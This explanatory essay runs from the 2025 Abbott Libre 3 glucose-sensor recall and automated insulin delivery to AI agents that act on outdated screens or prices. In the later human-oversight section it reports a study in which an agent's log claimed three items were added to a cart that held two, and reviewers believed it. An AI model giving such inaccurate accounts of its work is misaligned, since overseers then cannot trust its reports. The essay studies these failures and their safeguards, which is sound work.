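On 24 November 2025, Abbott announced that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could give falsely low readings. Abbott (2025) traced the fault to one of several production lines. About 3 million sensors from that line had gone to the United States, and roughly half had already expired or been used. Worldwide, the company had received reports of 736 severe adverse events, 57 of them in the United States, and seven deaths, all outside the United States.

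The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put the recall in its most serious class on 4 February 2026. FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* states that reported serious injuries had risen to 860 by 7 January, while reported deaths remained at seven. These reports associate the harm with the fault but do not prove that a false reading caused each case. We also cannot calculate an injury rate from them, because the injury count is worldwide and the figure of 3 million sensors covers only the US.

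The FDA warned that people who believed a false low reading might eat too much carbohydrate, or skip or delay their insulin. The Libre 3 Plus also works with the Omnipod 5, which would automatically pause insulin in response to a false low. Insulet warns that a long pause can lead to ketoacidosis or death. The FDA's figures do not show how many of the injured people had an automated pump.

In 2024, Abbott recalled a small number of Libre 3 sensors for the opposite fault, falsely high readings. The FDA listed two injuries and no deaths for that recall.

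### A steady line at the wrong level

A pump can detect a missing reading with a clock, but it needs some evidence of the actual glucose level to detect a false one. A faulty sensor may still send readings every five minutes that are within the normal range and change at a believable rate.

Automation can also hide the error. Suppose a sensor always reads 60 mg/dL too low, and the pump's target is 110. The algorithm reduces insulin until the reading settles around 110, when the true value is 170. If the sensor reads 40 too high, the true value settles around 70, at the edge of a dangerous low. In both cases the wearer sees a nearly flat line at the target, which looks like excellent control. The autopilot on the Royal Majesty similarly kept the ship's estimated position on its route while the ship itself drifted towards the shoal.

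The Omnipod has a check that catches some of these errors. If it has paused insulin or delivered the maximum for a long time and the reading has barely responded, it alerts the wearer to test their blood glucose. The check works well for a sensor stuck at 65 mg/dL, since glucose should rise without insulin. It may miss a sensor that consistently reads 60 mg/dL too low, because true glucose rises during the pause and the reading rises with it, as it would with an accurate sensor.

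### Why a drop of blood helps

A finger-prick test avoids both the tissue lag and the sensor's faults, because it measures blood with a separate instrument. According to Slovenske novice's *Naprava bi jim morala rešiti življenje, a jih je ubila!*, which draws on NBC News, a 71-year-old user of Abbott's sensors went to the emergency department several times because of low readings. A finger-prick test at the hospital showed that her glucose was normal, which she could not have established as certainly from the sensor's graph.

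It is hard to know when to check a sensor reading with a blood meter. The FDA and Abbott advise doing so when readings don't match a person's symptoms or expectations. Symptoms are a useful second source, but some people stop feeling their lows after years of diabetes, and a sleeping person may not notice them. In WTOP's *What you should know about wearable glucose monitors in wake of recall* (2026), the endocrinologist Vandhna Sharma gives stricter advice to confirm every low reading with a finger-prick. That would have exposed many of the false lows from Abbott's sensors, but it would not help with falsely high readings, which can hide a real low.

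A blood test must also be independent of the sensor to be useful. Medtronic tells users not to enter the sensor's reading when the pump prompts for a blood reading, because the pump would then be comparing the sensor with itself. On newer Omnipods, the wearer only has to tap "OK" after testing, so the pump cannot verify that anyone has tested.

Blood readings also go stale. Medtronic advises against using one more than 12 minutes old, and glucose falling at 3 mg/dL a minute drops by 36 mg/dL in that time. During such a fall, the sensor's lag alone accounts for a gap of 30 mg/dL between meter and sensor, so a disagreement between them doesn't always indicate a fault. Comparing the two is most informative when glucose is steady.

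The 780G uses blood glucose readings to recalibrate its sensor, but rejects any that differ too much from the sensor's latest value. Medtronic then tells the user to check the blood reading and try again. The rule helps catch faulty blood tests, such as those spoiled by sugar on the fingers, but the more inaccurate the sensor is, the more likely the system is to reject a correct reading. If a second test with clean hands agrees with the first, the user has good reason to distrust the sensor.

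A different kind of sensor could provide some of this evidence without a finger-prick. In August 2026, the FDA authorised Abbott's Libre Duo, which continuously measures both glucose and ketones, the acids that build up when the body lacks insulin (FDA, 2026). If a false low reading made a pump withhold insulin for hours, rising ketones could reveal the mistake. They would not reveal an insulin overdose, and a fault affecting the whole device could spoil both measurements.

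### Better than dosing by hand

Despite these errors, automated delivery has consistently improved glucose control in trials. *Efficacy of automated insulin delivery systems in people with type 1 diabetes* (Stahl-Pehe, Shokri-Mashhadi and colleagues, 2025) combined 46 randomised trials with 4,113 participants. People using the more advanced hybrid systems had glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL for almost six hours a day more (24 percentage points) than people using ordinary insulin pumps. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gain of 22 percentage points across ten trials with 786 adults.

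The evidence on low glucose is much weaker. Stahl-Pehe and colleagues rated the effect on time below 70 mg/dL as very uncertain. They also found signs that trials with disappointing results had gone unpublished, and industry had supported most of the studies to some degree. The 24-point figure may also be too high, because most of the trials compared automation with pumps that already came with a sensor, and the comparison with ordinary pumps is largely indirect.

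A 2019 trial by Sue Brown and colleagues is a fairer test of the automation itself, because every participant had a pump and a sensor. Over six months, 112 people used Control-IQ and 56 adjusted their own insulin. The automated group spent 11 percentage points more of their time in range, about 2.6 hours a day, and slightly less time with glucose below 70 mg/dL.

These trials measured time in range with a glucose sensor, so they share a weakness with the Army's landings at Yuma, where the helicopter's own navigation unit measured the errors. An algorithm that uses a sensor's readings to set insulin doses will tend to look good when the same sensor measures the results. Brown and colleagues also measured HbA1c, a blood marker of average glucose over the previous two to three months. It was 0.33 percentage points lower with automation, a modest difference, but one that confirms the improvement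 was real.

Automated delivery probably works better than manual dosing because people dosing by hand have older readings or cannot respond to them as often. Someone who tests their blood every six hours acts on a reading that is three hours old on average, while most sensors lag by 5 to 15 minutes. Someone who wears a sensor but doses by hand has the same readings as the algorithm, but cannot adjust the dose every five minutes all night.

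Frequent adjustment also makes a bad reading less harmful. Medtronic does not want people to dose from its sensor in manual mode, yet its automated mode gives corrections from the same readings without anyone's approval. The risks differ because a person who acts on one false reading may inject several units at once and then go to sleep, while an algorithm can cut back five minutes later if the next reading is lower. This advantage disappears if the sensor stays wrong for days, as Abbott's could.

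The wearer must also be able to manage without the algorithm. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial of a fully automated system in 26 adults who needed dialysis. Their glucose was in the target range 53% of the time with the system, compared with 38% on their usual treatment. One participant had severe hypoglycemia during the automated period, while the algorithm was not running.

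## Software agents that act on an outdated screen or record

An AI agent that operates a computer gets new information only when it takes a screenshot, opens a page or queries a database, whereas an insulin pump normally receives a new glucose reading automatically every few minutes. A language model reasons about the result for seconds or minutes before choosing an action, such as a click or a payment, which software then carries out. Until the agent looks again, a page can reload, a colleague can edit a file, or a shop can raise a price without the agent noticing.

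Suppose an agent finds at 12:00 that an item costs 40 dollars and asks its user for permission to buy it. The shop raises the price to 60 dollars at 12:04, and the user approves the purchase at 12:10. If the agent then presses the "buy" button, it spends 20 dollars more than the user agreed to, although neither the agent nor the user misread anything.

Security researchers call this gap "time of check to time of use". The term comes from ordinary programs, which may check that a file is safe and open it a moment later, after someone has replaced it. In the purchase, the agent checked the price at 12:00, and the user approved at 12:10 based on a price that was already ten minutes old. If the agent finishes another job first and buys the item at 12:15, the approval is five minutes old and the price fifteen. The user agreed to buy the item at 40 dollars, so the approval does not authorize the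 agent to buy it at whatever price it has by then.

### How long agents look away

*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of the time between an agent observing the screen and acting on it. This delay averaged 6.5 seconds on OSWorld, a standard set of desktop tasks, and ranged from about 4 to 15 seconds on Android phones. In the paper's own tests on 100 OSWorld tasks, 17.4% of an ordinary agent's steps were stale, meaning that the action suited the screenshot but no longer the screen. Adding a small model that monitored the screen continuously cut this to 8.3%. The agent's success rate rose only from 66.3% to 68.0%, which is within the variation between runs, so many of the stale steps probably did little lasting harm.

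*Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) points out that in most computer use nothing changes until the agent acts. An outdated screen or record is dangerous mainly when it shows things that other people and programs also change, such as prices, stock, calendars and shared budgets.

Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, built five small tasks that they could either pause or leave running while the agent reasoned. In one, the agent had to click a moving balloon. The agent always succeeded when the task was paused and always failed when the balloon kept moving at 8 pixels a second, even though its clicks arrived before the deadline. They then compared three ways of handling a change, with 100 trials of each.

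| Change while the agent reasons | Keep the action | Start reasoning again | Update only the click or text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon drifts at 2 pixels/s | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon drifts at 4 pixels/s | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps once, then stays still | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Login code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |

Starting again added up to 6.1 seconds, and by then a drifting balloon had moved. At the lower speed, this delay turned a click that would have hit into a miss. Updating the click took about a thousandth of a second, but it relied on code written for each task. Updating also couldn't help in a trading task where the signal reversed and the opposite action became the right one.

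In the shopping example, updating is the right response if the "buy" button has moved down the page. If the price has changed, the user has to decide again, because software that replaced 40 with 60 and carried on would complete the purchase without the user's consent.

### Agents seldom consider how old their information is

An agent may also reuse a price from earlier in a conversation instead of looking it up again. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) asked people whether an agent should answer from what it already had or look again, given how much time had passed. They tested 18 language models on the cases where people clearly agreed. Without time stamps, the best model scored just over 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. With a time stamp on every message, no model exceeded 65%.

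The time stamps made most models look again more often, even when people considered it unnecessary. A general reminder that time had passed did almost nothing. Detailed rules with examples helped some of the stronger models, and Cheng and colleagues greatly improved smaller models by training them on people's judgements. These models were from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. But designers who only add time stamps to an agent's messages shouldn't assume that the agent will use them.

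### Checking again at the last moment

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey from July 2026, lists only two papers on this problem in agents. The earlier one, *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025), examined 66 tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work. In 56 of them, an early step read something that a later step assumed had not changed.

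Three countermeasures were tested with GPT-4o. Rewriting the user's instructions to discourage risky plans reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 out of 66 to 53. A monitor that looked for risky pairs of steps caught just 14% of the vulnerable plans. Fusing two steps into one operation shortened the gap between them from 1.7 seconds to 0.07. Together, the three reduced the share of executed runs with a vulnerability from 12% to 8%. That 12% is hard to reconcile with 55 vulnerable plans out of 66, so the two figures probably count different things. Fusing looks the most useful of the three, but it also removes the pause in which a user could approve the second step.

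A simpler remedy is for the agent to reread the page just before acting. At 12:10 it would see 60 dollars, stop and ask again. In Su and colleagues' tests, an existing method that compared the screen around the target before each click cut stale steps from 17.4% to 12.2% and made the average task about 5% longer. On 49 web tasks with changing pages, however, success fell from 39.5% to 33.3%, because the method could not distinguish a harmless refresh from a change that mattered. With a watcher that Su and colleagues trained to judge such changes, success was 44.2%. With so few tasks, chance could explain part of these differences.

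Reading the price again shortens the gap, but the price can still change between the second reading and the payment. A conditional write prevents the order from going through if the record has changed. The shop's database gives each record a version number that goes up with every change. At 12:00 the agent reads a price of 40 dollars and version 17, and it later sends an order that is valid only for version 17. The change at 12:04 created version 18, so the database rejects the order. The database compares the versions and records the order as a single operation, so the record cannot change between the two steps.

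Making an order conditional on the record's version adds almost no work if the record hasn't changed. If it has, the shop rejects the order, and the agent has to read the record again and perhaps interrupt the user. Even a corrected spelling in the item's description creates a new version, so a condition on the price itself causes fewer needless rejections. The shop has to support such conditions, though, and an agent that works only by clicking on screenshots usually can't send one. A matching version also doesn't prove that the record is right. If the warehouse has sold its last item but nobody has updated the stock count, the order still goes through.

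Peng and Wu (2026) tested this kind of protection in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*. In one test, 256 simulated transfers competed for a budget that had room for 50. Software that checked the budget first and paid afterwards let through about 80 transfers, while software that tied each check to its payment let through exactly 50.

### Keeping an approval valid while the user decides

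Designers disagree about what should stay fixed while a request waits for an answer. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that saves the proposed action with all its details and resumes from that copy after approval. In a purchase, this prevents the agent from changing the order unnoticed, though the shop can still change the price. In *Right to History* (2026), an approved action goes through the system's permission checks again, and a request that nobody answers in time counts as refused. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) goes further and ties each approval to the current state, an expiry time and a single use. If a user approves an invoice and the company then blocks the vendor, the approval is no longer valid.

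Rechecking protects the user's money but can waste their effort. Peng and Wu simulated approvals that took one second while other purchases drew on the same budget. In this deliberately crowded test, rechecking at the end prevented overspending, but every pending approval failed because a competing purchase had used the money. Reserving the money when the request went out let every approval succeed. Similarly, a shop could hold the item at 40 dollars for 15 minutes.

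Reservations shift the burden to other people by delaying their purchases. In Peng and Wu's largest test, with 64 teams, only 12% of unrelated purchases went through during the one-second wait, compared with 18% with rechecking. Much of that delay came from the prototype's overhead. Peng and Wu used scripts instead of real users, and a person who takes ten minutes would tie up the money 600 times as long.

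An expiry time limits how long a reservation or an approval lasts, but it has to start at the right moment. If the approval in the example were valid for five minutes from the user's click, the agent could still buy at 12:14 based on a price from 12:00. The five minutes should run from when the agent read the price. The request would then have expired at 12:05, and the user would have received a new one showing 60 dollars.

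Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, suggest setting the period from how close the situation is to a limit and how fast it has been moving:

validity period = distance to the limit / recent rate of change.

If the user would pay up to 50 dollars and the price has been moving by about 2 dollars a minute, a price of 40 dollars can be relied on for (50 − 40) / 2 = 5 minutes. In five simulated systems, between 3.4% and 24.7% of approvals that were right when given had become wrong eight simulation steps later. Limiting approvals to the calculated period reduced this to between 0% and 1.8%. Some of the improvement may come from rejecting more actions, including safe ones. The approvals came from software, so the experiment did not test how people would react to the extra requests.

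The rule works poorly when prices change suddenly. If the price had stayed at 40 dollars for a month before jumping to 60, its recent rate of change would have been close to zero, and the approval would have stayed valid for the longest period the designer allowed. Shraga and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate can lag behind an abrupt change. A stated condition, such as "buy one today if the total is at most 50 dollars", works better if the shop checks it as part of the order. It also lets the agent buy at 45 dollars without asking again, but the user has to think of a sensible limit beforehand.

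Some evidence suggests that people will set conditions. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 16 people used a permission tool that offered scoped approvals and let them write rules, such as never sending a tax form to others. They chose scoped permissions in 46.3% of decisions, compared with 13.3% with an ordinary prompt, and 15 of the 16 preferred the new tool. But those rules concerned what the agent was allowed to do, and people may find it harder to choose a limit on a changing price.

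### Whether the reviewer would notice

The approval request could also show the age of the data and what has changed, for example "40 dollars at 12:00, 60 dollars now". This takes one fresh reading and a few seconds of the user's time, without adding an interruption, because the user is already looking at the request. It should help, but only if people read the request. Before the permission study, only 3 of the 16 participants said they read such prompts carefully.

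*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people review a computer-using agent, with 12 participants in each. In the first, participants and the agent together got wrong one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve calculations of ticket savings. In the failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three items as added to the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart contained only two. The error was not caused by a change over time, but it shows how a reviewer can accept the agent's record without checking what it describes. A user who sees "40 dollars" in an approval request is likewise relying on the agent's record.

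Participants also wanted to leave the agent running while they did other work, which is how a request can end up waiting ten minutes. In the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy barely changed, and they were more confident in the agent's answer when they missed an error. The samples were small, but *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people using a coding agent, also found that participants were often highly confident while missing hidden defects.

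More requests for approval could make oversight worse. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described giving up on reviewing permission information because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agent incidents and found 80 in which automatic approval played a part. Short expiry times increase the number of requests. If one approval in three expires before use, and each renewal has the same chance of expiring, 20 purchases need 30 approvals on average.

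These studies do not establish whether showing the age of a price helps people catch a stale one. An experiment could borrow the design of *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), in which 80 volunteers made 960 decisions to approve or deny an agent's actions, using one of four interfaces. The researchers would change some prices while a request was awaiting approval and show only half the participants the price's age and the change. They would also need to count how often people refused purchases that were still fine.

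### Actions that can be undone

An agent can ask for approval less often if its mistakes are easy to reverse. The agent in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies asks before actions it cannot undo. If a shop allows free cancellation for an hour, an agent could place an order, compare the 60 dollars on the receipt with the 40 dollars the user approved, and cancel. Software should compare the prices because people reviewing finished work miss many errors.

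Some actions are reversible only because the system delays them. An email program with an "undo" option, for example, waits a few seconds before sending a message. A longer delay gives more time to catch a mistake, but whatever the message describes may change in the meantime. Cancelling an order may not undo all its effects. The refund may take days, and if the agent bought the last item, another customer may already have gone elsewhere. The studies of reviewers did not test whether people notice a purchase based on outdated information in time to cancel it.
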